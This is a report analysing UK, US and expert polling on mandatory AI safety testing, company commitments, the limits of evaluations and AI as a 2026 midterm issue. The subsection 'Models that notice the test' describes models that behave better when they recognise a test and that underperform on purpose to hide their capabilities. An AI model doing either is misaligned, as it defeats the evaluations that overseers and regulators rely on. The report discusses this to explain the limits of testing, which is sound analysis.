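| ControlAI | 16–17 Jan 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Mandatory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% support |
| TIME | Same poll | Same sample | A law requiring developers to prove systems safe before release | 87% support |
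| Parker | Sept 2025 | 1,928 UK adults | Mandatory safety testing | 82% support |
| Parker | Same poll | Same sample | No rollout until a product is proved safe, even if this slows things down | 89% agree |
| Stone | Dec 2025 | 2,911 UK adults | Government power to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, or voluntary safety management by companies | 78% to 10% |
| Figueiredo | Published March 2026 | UK adults | Mandatory testing of products for AI-related harms before release | About 80% support |

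About 80% of respondents supported compulsory testing in each of the three polls that asked about it directly, although the sponsors had different concerns. AISI tests the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, while the Internet Watch Foundation worries about abuse images. A test designed for one could easily miss the other. The similar results suggest that many Britons want AI tested without having a particular test in mind. Americans similarly gave about equal support to six different proposals in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey.

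ControlAI reports 87% support for its most popular proposal, which it describes as a "safety regime for AI development". TIME gives the same figure for a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The two may be describing the same question, but TIME's description is far more specific. Neither quotes the question or mentions any objection to the proposal, so readers can't tell how much the wording raised support.

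The clearest evidence that Britons prefer mandatory oversight comes from Stone, because YouGov asked respondents to choose between two positions. One was that the government should be able to "investigate, audit, and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems" built by major technology firms. The other was that leading companies should be trusted to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy does not slow innovation. The first position drew 78% support, including 44% who strongly preferred it, and 11% were unsure.

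Both positions contained loaded words ("risky" and "bureaucracy"). The first also combined three powers, so the result does not show how many people would support audits but not the power to halt a system. It did not mention release, so it could also describe action against a product already on sale.

Another question in the survey asked people to choose between "strong laws" and trusting companies to innovate responsibly, and 85% chose strong laws while 10% chose trusting companies. Opposition was the same on the question that listed actual powers, but the share who were unsure was about 5 points higher. Some people who want strong laws seem to be unsure about the details, not opposed to them.

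When YouGov asked whether the National Health Service should share anonymised patient data with companies to develop treatments, opponents led by only 7 points. Since respondents did not always favour the more cautious option by a large margin, the large majority for government powers over AI is unlikely to reflect only a habit of picking the safer-sounding answer.

The 89% in Parker's article is weaker evidence because it comes from an agree-or-disagree statement, and people tend to agree with such statements. In the same poll, 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI "even if this means lighter rules". At least 27% must have agreed with both statements (89 + 38 − 100), although lighter rules could well mean releasing products without proof of safety. The tendency to agree may explain some of this overlap, but it can't explain most of the 89%, because then more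 people would have agreed with the statement about lighter rules too.

"Close regulation" appears to be less popular than proof of safety, even when both come with a warning about delay. In May 2026, two-thirds of the British public told King's College London that AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. That is over 20 points below the 89% who supported proof of safety. American polls found a similar gap between safety rules and government oversight, though differences in samples and answer options may explain part of the British gap.

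### What the probability sample adds

British support is also high outside opt-in panels. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) used a panel of randomly selected people, and 62% of those invited took part. NatCen also interviewed 222 people by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to answer by phone.

Respondents rated how important it was that the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, had each of four powers:

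- to stop the use of an AI product that causes harm
- to monitor the risks of AI systems
- to set safety standards
- to obtain safety information from developers

The 88% result was for the first power. Parker reports that support was 89% when the institute polled on a similar power the following year. Both results concern products that turn out to be harmful, not tests before release.

None of the four powers would explicitly let a regulator run its own tests on a model. The last comes closest, but a regulator could exercise it by reading the developer's test results, without access to the model.

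### Has British demand for rules grown?

In two surveys, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. In 2022/23, 62% chose laws and regulation, and in 2024, 72% did. NatCen says people across the political spectrum widely shared this view. The second survey added Northern Ireland and oversampled some minority groups. Weighting corrects for the oversampling, but the Ada Lovelace Institute still treats the increase only as a sign of a trend.

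Stone links the 62% and 72% with the 89% from Parker's poll and his own 85%, and describes a line that has been "climbing consistently for years". But only the first two figures come from the same question. The other two measure agreement with a statement about delay and a preference for strong laws, so they can't extend the trend.

Support for a stricter policy may not have changed much. In October 2023, 60% of Britons thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). In January 2025, 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. YouGov ran both polls, but the proposals differed, so a small change in opinion could have gone unnoticed.

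Opinium conducted a newer poll of UK adults after AI researchers publicly warned in autumn 2026 that the technology might kill everyone. It found that 69% wanted more AI regulation and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. In a result more relevant to testing, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop it altogether. Those who chose a pause might accept a good test as one of the safeguards, but the figures do not show which safeguards would satisfy them.

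### A popular job for a little-known institute

Far more Britons support testing by AISI than have an opinion of it. In January 2025, 82% supported mandatory testing by the institute and 74% supported giving it the powers of a regulator. That December, Stone found that 54% of adults had no opinion of it, 27% viewed it unfavourably and 19% favourably. If at least as many had no opinion in January, then at least 36% of adults supported mandatory testing by a body they had no opinion of (82 + 54 − 100). These people could hardly have had a firm view of AISI, though they may have firmly believed that someone should test AI.

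"Independent regulators" had the best rating of any institution in Stone's survey, with favourable views outnumbering unfavourable ones by 26 points. Stone takes the contrast with AISI as a sign that people want a body with legal powers that is independent of ministers, though the flattering label "independent" could also explain much of the gap. Americans likewise favoured independent experts as testers in Gallup's 2025 poll, which did not name any particular experts.

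In Stone's survey, 80% of Britons distrusted the government's ability to control AI, and 48% did not trust it at all. No participant in his five focus groups could name a person they trusted on the subject.

When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be most responsible for safe AI, 58% named an independent regulator and 58% named the companies that develop it, so at least 16% named both. People aged 18 to 44 were more likely to choose the companies, and those over 55 a regulator. Someone who holds a company responsible for making its model safe might still want a regulator to check it.

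The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, also polled 3,727 adults with Ipsos in June 2025. According to Stone, most thought that the government, not companies, should be mainly responsible for making sure AI is safe. The institute concluded that ministers must make AI systems worthy of the public's trust, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. Because the Tony Blair Institute's aims differ from ControlAI's, their similar findings make it less likely that campaigners' questions created the demand for government action.

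Most of the leading AI developers are foreign to Britons, which also gives them a reason for caution that Americans lack. Favourable views of "AI technology companies" trailed unfavourable ones by 24 points in Stone's survey, and by 33 points when YouGov called them "US AI technology companies". Some British support for government powers may therefore come from unease about depending on the United States, and safety tests would not remove that unease.

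### The same question in several countries

Separate polls don't give a reliable ranking of countries because their questions differ. Two multi-country surveys each put the same question to everyone, but neither result is about testing.

In spring 2024, researchers asked people in 11 countries about an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Majorities supported one in every country, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). A gap of about 20 points is too large to be due to chance in national samples of normal size. But translation can change how strong a proposal sounds, and people in some countries are more willing to say they don't know. Such an authority might also monitor and regulate AI without testing any models.

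In the same survey, opinion on regulating AI at work depended heavily on what happened to jobs. Support for strict regulation was highest when AI cut jobs without bringing firms extra profit, and much lower when it also created new jobs. This finding is about employers' use of AI, which checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities would do little to address.

The other survey covered the most powerful systems. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Canada and the United States) for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the results, says that between 45% and 51% in each country thought AI was advanced enough and wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems. Between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue because they expected great benefits.

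Countries differed little on the pause, with a range of 6 points. Each country's margin of error was 2.2 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points between any two (√(2.2² + 2.2²) = 3.1). Only the differences between countries near opposite ends of the range are likely to be real. Even Americans who had voted for Trump leaned towards a pause, by 44% to 40%.

Older and broader questions produced more agreement. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports on a survey of 9,350 people in ten European countries and 4,000 Americans in early 2023. Large majorities in both Europe and the United States agreed that AI needs careful management, and the share who "totally agree" had grown over about five years. This is weak evidence of support for outside checks, because people who would leave that management entirely to developers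 could also agree.

Almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast, according to Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The campaign, which wants stronger rules, also writes that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its own figure is 46%. Neither result shows whether Australians support mandatory safety testing or independent audits.

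### Trust, existing law and hope

People do not seem to need much trust in their government to want it to act on AI. Stone divided Britons into six groups by their attitudes to AI. Only 3% of Alarmed Populists and 10% of Pragmatic Sceptics trusted the government to control AI, yet more than nine in ten people in both groups wanted strong laws. This is partly because Stone used concern about AI to define the groups, and worried people are likely to want laws whatever they think of the government.

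Similarly, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI of the nationalities Stanford HAI compared, but one of the strongest preferences for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment. The two studies covered different countries, so they can't show that distrust increases support, but they suggest that support doesn't depend on trust.

There is also little sign that having a law reduces demand for more caution. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks, a form of mandatory self-testing. Britain and the United States have no comparable national law. Yet support for a pause varied by no more than 6 points across the six countries in Public First's poll. If the Act had reassured Europeans, support should have been much lower in Germany, France and Spain than in the other three countries. But many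 Europeans may not know what the Act requires, and the EU had postponed several of its other obligations that July.

The 2024 survey does not establish whether the AI Act explains why support for an authority was about 20 points lower in Italy than in Britain. The first parts of the Act took effect only in February 2025, after the survey, and support was just as low in South Korea, which is outside the EU.

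Hopes for AI's benefits are more clearly linked to opinion, at least on AI at work, since people in the 11-country survey wanted looser rules when AI created jobs. Six in ten Britons think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). This pessimism could be one reason British support for an authority was so high, although the two surveys were two years apart.

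People who are optimistic about AI can also want strict rules. Savanta surveyed more than 5,000 people for *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a tracker published by DSIT, the British government department responsible for AI policy. According to UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI*, 43% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33% expected a negative one. The 88% who thought regulators should be able to stop harmful products must include many optimists, because only 57% of people were not optimistic.

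Online polls in countries with uneven internet access often include too many educated city dwellers, which would probably make a population look more hopeful about AI than it is. In Stone's survey, 29% of Londoners were excited about AI, compared with 19% of all adults. In the King's College London survey, 43% of university students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the general public.

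Such a sample would not necessarily understate support for testing. The Pragmatic Sceptics in Stone's survey are mostly well educated, and 82% of them use AI, but they are among the strongest supporters of legal controls.

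## Do specialists and AI company staff agree with the public?

Specialists in AI governance support outside audits of powerful models at least as strongly as the public does. AI researchers in general are far more hopeful about the technology than other Americans, but about as likely to worry that the government will regulate it too little. No one appears to have published a representative survey of AI company staff, though more than a thousand have signed a letter about slowing AI development.

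### Governance specialists on audits

The closest specialist counterpart to the public polls is a spring 2023 survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked experts what the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce its risks. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. To find experts, they chose relevant organisations, picked people within them and added some individuals from elsewhere. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 answered. They compared 25 staff of AI developers, 13 academics and 13 people from non-profits and think tanks, though respondents could name more than one sector.

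Respondents rated 50 statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed that developers "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", so at least 24 of the 25 developer staff supported audits. The same share agreed that developers should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people.

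Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise rather than at random, so the survey can't show what AI researchers in general thought. They acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Non-response matters less, because even if all 41 people who did not reply had rejected audits, 54% of those invited (50 of 92) would still have supported them.

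The result is harder to compare with public opinion because the statements were about what developers should do, not what the law should require. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that respondents would have agreed less with more specific statements. Agreement was weaker when a statement involved the government. On a scale from −2 to 2, third-party audits averaged 1.8, while notifying "appropriate state actors" before deployment averaged 0.9. Support for notification was lowest among developer staff, at 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. In Gallup's 2025 poll, American adults also preferred testing by independent experts to testing by the government.

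In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to asking about a legal requirement. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They asked respondents to assume that the law required the measures, companies carried them out well and competent regulators supervised them. Between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would effectively reduce it.

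| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, April–May 2023 | 51 specialists in AI safety and governance | Should developers commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models? | 98% agree |
| Uuk and colleagues, published November 2024 | 76 experts in AI safety and other fields | Would third-party audits before deployment effectively reduce this risk? | 62% to 87% agree, depending on the risk |
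| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 American adults | Should independent review be required before the most powerful systems are deployed? | 89% support |

The other 38% of the experts did not necessarily oppose audits. Someone who doubts that an audit would protect elections can still want one that checks whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Uuk and colleagues also report that 98% of the experts considered such audits technically feasible. But respondents could only mark a measure as not feasible, so the 98% seems to include everyone who didn't mark audits that way. Only 8% of the sample, about six people, came from industry, and three of the paper's six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The team also chose the 27 measures partly because experts had already recommended them.

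No one appears to have surveyed specialists on the audit question again in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the 2026 security breaches made them more supportive of audits or more doubtful that audits would catch such problems.

### AI researchers are hopeful but want regulation

The best comparison of a wider group of experts with the public comes from Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a probability panel in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so they included many people who do not work on safety. Because nobody knows the makeup of the whole profession well enough to weight such a sample, the results describe only the experts who replied.

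The last two rows of the table come from the Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same study.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
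| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public differ widely on jobs and on AI's overall effect, but hardly at all on regulation. Among the experts, 56% worried about too little regulation and 15% were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 41% held the first view without the second. Many people who expect AI to do good evidently still want the government to regulate it, as the British polls also suggest.

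Pew's questions on regulation do not measure support for testing itself. An expert who worries about weak regulation might be thinking of privacy or bias, and might consider pre-release tests a poor way to address either.

Experts' trust in AI developers also varies with where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. University experts may therefore see more need for outside testers than those in industry, but Pew did not report on that.

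Experts seem less eager for regulation when the danger is more speculative. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared AI researchers with the public on how to handle AI that might have experiences such as pleasure or pain. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public averaged 0.81 on whether governments should pass regulation now, while the researchers averaged −0.09, close to neutral. But the researchers rejected never regulating such systems at least as firmly as the public did (−1.17 against −0.99), so they may have objected more to the timing than to regulation itself.

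Self-interest could also separate the two groups. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 76 people who research or develop AI with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. They asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against. Among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% were in favour. A consent rule would make practitioners' work slower and more expensive, as could mandatory testing. But the size of the gap is uncertain because they recruited through email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site.

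In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change.

### Company staff: signatures without a survey

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The statement also mentions a possible need to buy time to "strengthen oversight" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta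 (Fortune, 2026).

A first-day copy of the list of the open letter's signatories, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The signatures include 533 from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI staff, 191 from Google staff and 62 from Meta staff. By the next day the total had reached 1,224, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

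These signatures show that many employees were willing to back the statement, but they do not show what share of employees agreed with it. 533 signatures would be a majority at a company of 1,000 people, but only about a tenth of a company of 5,000. Even with a reliable headcount, the share who agreed would be unknown, because people who did not sign may have disagreed, missed the statement or avoided petitions on principle.

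Some employees may have signed more readily because their employers approved, which makes the signatures harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An earlier letter, from 2024, had 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about risks, and six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The rise from 13 signatures to more than 1,100 doesn't measure a change of opinion, since the two letters made different requests and only the second had company endorsements.

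"Pacing the Frontier" is also weak evidence of employees' views on testing, because its main request concerns the speed of development. An employee could want the option of a slowdown and still think compulsory audits would achieve little.

Statements by individuals are even less representative. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. People whose job is to prevent this may well think it more likely than their colleagues do.

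AIWI, an organisation that studies how employees raise concerns about AI, is running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has promised a report. It wants to learn how companies manage risk and how employees experience it, but may not ask for their views on outside testing. Until the report comes out, the main evidence on company staff is from the 25 developer employees in the 2023 survey, whom the researchers chose for their knowledge of AI safety and governance.

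### What the companies have promised

Company leaders moved closer to public opinion in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules.

Embedded evaluators could notice problems during training that a short test before release would miss. But the commitments are voluntary, like those in the White House Accord later that month, and a company that invites evaluators in can usually decide what they see. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is closer to what most Americans told AIPI they preferred, though such rules could require only self-testing and not independent testing.

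Companies have a commercial reason to prefer a law to a voluntary promise, because a law would impose the same delay on their competitors. Axios described the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" as acknowledging that no company could risk slowing down alone. A law could also benefit the largest developers in other ways. Foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey named regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators, as one of their main worries. Many members of the public also suspect that companies draft rules mainly for their own benefit.

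The companies' record since then is short, and their earlier record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company had worked with a range of outside testers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments, and it gave none of them an overall grade above C+. These grades depend on the reviewers' judgment.

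Written policies also leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% for third-party vetting of its testing methods. The developer said it worked with outside experts on some evaluations but had no fixed arrangement for regular vetting.

### Can the tests do what people expect?

Pollsters usually ask the public whether AI should be tested, but not how well the tests work. Many specialists who favour audits have serious doubts about current methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that thorough auditing of frontier developers does not yet exist. Outside assessments vary widely in rigour and in how much access testers get, and published accounts often omit the methods.

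Even a well-run test gives limited assurance. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to make a model misbehave and never succeed. The model's true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would get through all 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times over a million similar requests from users.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as passing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on evaluating language models, found no universal threshold or "safety floor" supported by the evidence. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that policymakers now demand. These objections are stronger against a law that treats a passed test as proof of safety than against one that uses tests to look for known dangers.

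Supporters of audits reply that imperfect tests still find real problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites outside tests that led developers to fix flaws before release, and it proposes grading audits by how much assurance they give, so that a brief check is not mistaken for a thorough one. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarises a panel discussion in which participants agreed that evaluation tools were narrow and quickly went out of date. They saw this as a reason to develop independent audits rather than wait for better tools.

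#### Models that notice the test

The calculation above assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a model may notice signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company or an unrealistically tidy task, and behave better than it otherwise would. It might also do a dangerous task badly on purpose and so appear less capable than it is. If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, running more of them will not help.

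Testers can respond by making their tasks look more like ordinary use, examining what happens inside the model, and checking its behaviour again after release. Looking inside a model requires much more access than customers have. Uuk and colleagues included such access for approved researchers among their 27 measures. In the 2023 survey, support for continued evaluation after deployment averaged 1.7, almost as high as support for audits before deployment.

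Later checks also matter because models change. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies often update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks. Specialists are less united on repeating the risk assessment after every significant update. This proposal averaged only 1.1 in the 2023 survey, and 14% of those who answered disagreed with it. The main public polls ask about a new model's release and do not mention updates.

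#### Who would do the work

There seems to be no reliable count of qualified auditors, but there are signs that the field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that most outside assessments look at what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and few examine how a company manages risk. The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire auditors by the same deadline, so they may be competing for the same people. Government testers face shortages too. CAISI has a small budget and no leader.

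Letting researchers from other developers examine a model before release was among the least popular ideas in the 2023 survey, with an average of 0.7. Competitors have the necessary skills, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's models. But such reviewers could learn a rival's secrets, or be lenient with a company that will soon review them.

Supporters of a mandate can answer that very few companies build frontier models, so a modest number of auditors could cover them at first. A legal requirement would also create steady demand for audits, encouraging more people to train for the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and evaluators have set up a forum for their field. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that legal protection for good-faith researchers would remove one barrier to outside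 testing. None of this would produce enough experienced auditors within a few months.

#### The burden on small developers

An audit would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's. A $1 million audit would add 1% to the budget for a model that cost $100 million to train, but 20% for one that cost $5 million. A start-up might also be less able to survive the wait for an auditor. Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rate how well audits would work, but left the effect of limited resources to future research.

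Lawmakers can protect small developers by setting a threshold, as SB 1047 did with training costs and Biden's executive order did with computing power. But a cheaper model could still be dangerous, especially as training methods improve. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that regulators combine such thresholds with evidence about how a model behaves. Pollsters who ask about the "most powerful" systems leave out most small developers, but they have not asked whether a small company with a dangerous model should have to pay for the same audit as OpenAI.

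## Does support for AI testing affect how people vote?

Support for AI testing probably decided few votes in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. More than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice, but far more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Someone can favour mandatory tests and still vote for a candidate who opposes them, because they prefer that candidate's party or because the candidate promises lower prices. Opinion on testing changes a vote only if the voter cares enough about the issue and sees a difference between the candidates on it.

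### What the exit polls asked

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The combined 56% was the lowest of the five issues. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reported 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living.

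The question did not mention testing, and it combined AI with data centres. Voters worried about higher electricity bills could give the same answer as voters worried that a model might escape human control. So could voters who wanted more data centres for the jobs, though they were probably a minority, since 76% opposed a new data centre in their own community.

Few people can have voted on AI alone. Since 56% of voters gave AI one of the top two ratings and 90% gave corruption one, at least 46% must have rated both that highly. That is more than four-fifths of those who gave AI a top-two rating.

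Results from other networks do not independently confirm these figures. CNN, CBS, NBC, three other broadcasters and the Associated Press shared one survey by the research firm SSRS, according to the AP's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews before the election and 25,000 at polling places in 15 states, combining random samples of voters with members of an opt-in panel.

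CBS's analysis of the survey shows that people can agree on an issue and vote differently. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Asked to pick one top issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News's overview of the exit polls (2026). About six in ten said President Trump was a factor in their House vote.

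### How much AI mattered to voters

AI's apparent importance to voters depends on how many issues respondents may choose. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites that result in its election analysis. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how registered voters rated each of 16 issues, without having to choose between them.

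| Poll (2026) | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Named the most important issue in their vote | Less than 1% |
| Navigator, October | Picked five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% |
| Exit poll, November | Rated AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Pew, published in October | Rated AI's importance to their vote | 44% very important |

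The New York Times/Siena question comes closest to measuring how many people might choose a candidate because of AI. It probably misses some, since a voter's second or third most important issue can still sway them if they are otherwise undecided. But the result makes it unlikely that AI decided the votes of close to 56% of the electorate.

In Pew's survey, AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. It was 40 points behind the economy but almost level with abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%), which have long mattered in American elections. Voters usually know where the parties stand on those two issues, but they less often know where the parties stand on AI.

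AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans, although equal shares of Democrats and Republicans had backed AIPI's testing bill in June. Republican members of Congress who ignore the subject therefore have less to fear from their own voters than those voters' support for testing would suggest.

### Would a position on AI win votes?

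Advocacy groups often poll competitive states and districts to show candidates that a policy is safe to support. The AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January 2026 and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races in February. In both polls, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. The similar result nationwide suggests that voters in close races think much like other Americans about guardrails, but it does not show that supporting them would win a candidate votes.

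*On Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) reports on University of Maryland surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 districts. In each one, at least 65% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans supported a government test of AI programs that make critical decisions. Support for government audits of programs already in use was lower, ranging from 58% to 77% of all respondents.

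The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found a similar result in Georgia, where both parties were competing hard. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in October. Nearly seven in ten said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats.

In a September Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy described the opposing candidate in the question as someone "more go, go, go".

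Opponents of state AI laws have made similar claims about their own policy. In December 2025, the firm Fabrizio Ward polled 1,000 registered voters for the group Building America's Future. *Fabrizio Poll* (Reyner, 2025) reported that candidates gained "a decisive political advantage" by supporting a single national AI standard that protected children and empowered parents. However, the figures in the article are about policy preferences rather than voting. In the poll, 53% preferred one federal standard and 33% preferred to let each state set its own. A candidate who read both polls could conclude that stricter guardrails and an end to state rules would each win votes.

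Asking voters whether a policy would make them "more likely to support" a candidate exaggerates the effect of almost any popular policy on their votes. Many respondents say yes to show that they like the policy. A loyal Democrat can truthfully say that strict AI rules would make her more likely to support a candidate, although she was going to vote for the Democrat anyway. The hypothetical candidate usually has no party and no position on prices or immigration, and the pollster tells every respondent where the candidate stands on AI, which many real voters never find out.

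A rough calculation shows how much smaller the effect on votes could be. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters prefer the candidate with stricter guardrails, but 900 of the 1,000 will vote for their usual party regardless. If the other 100 answer like everyone else, 70 of them prefer that candidate. If half of those 70 were already leaning that way, the issue could change 35 votes. That would decide a close race, but only if the opponent took the other side and all 35 voters noticed the difference.

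Pew included a neutral answer when it asked voters how they felt about political leaders who support building data centres nearby. Overall, 61% disliked such leaders and 8% liked them. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked them and 42% neither liked nor disliked them. Without the neutral answer, much of that indifference would have looked like opposition or support.

Poll answers about campaign money are also hard to reconcile with election results. In October, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash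 as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Yet 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, the main super PAC network opposed to strict AI regulation, won their races, as reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. This suggests that many voters either did not know about the money or did not mind it enough to abandon their party. It does not prove that the money did not hurt the candidates, because many were in safe seats.

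A conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's could measure the effect better if it compared invented candidates who differed in party, economic policy and position on AI testing. No one appears to have published a version that compares the influence of AI testing with that of other election issues.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Shortly before the election, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, according to Fortune's report on a late September AP-NORC poll. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

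Of the 3,526 registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October, 57% said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

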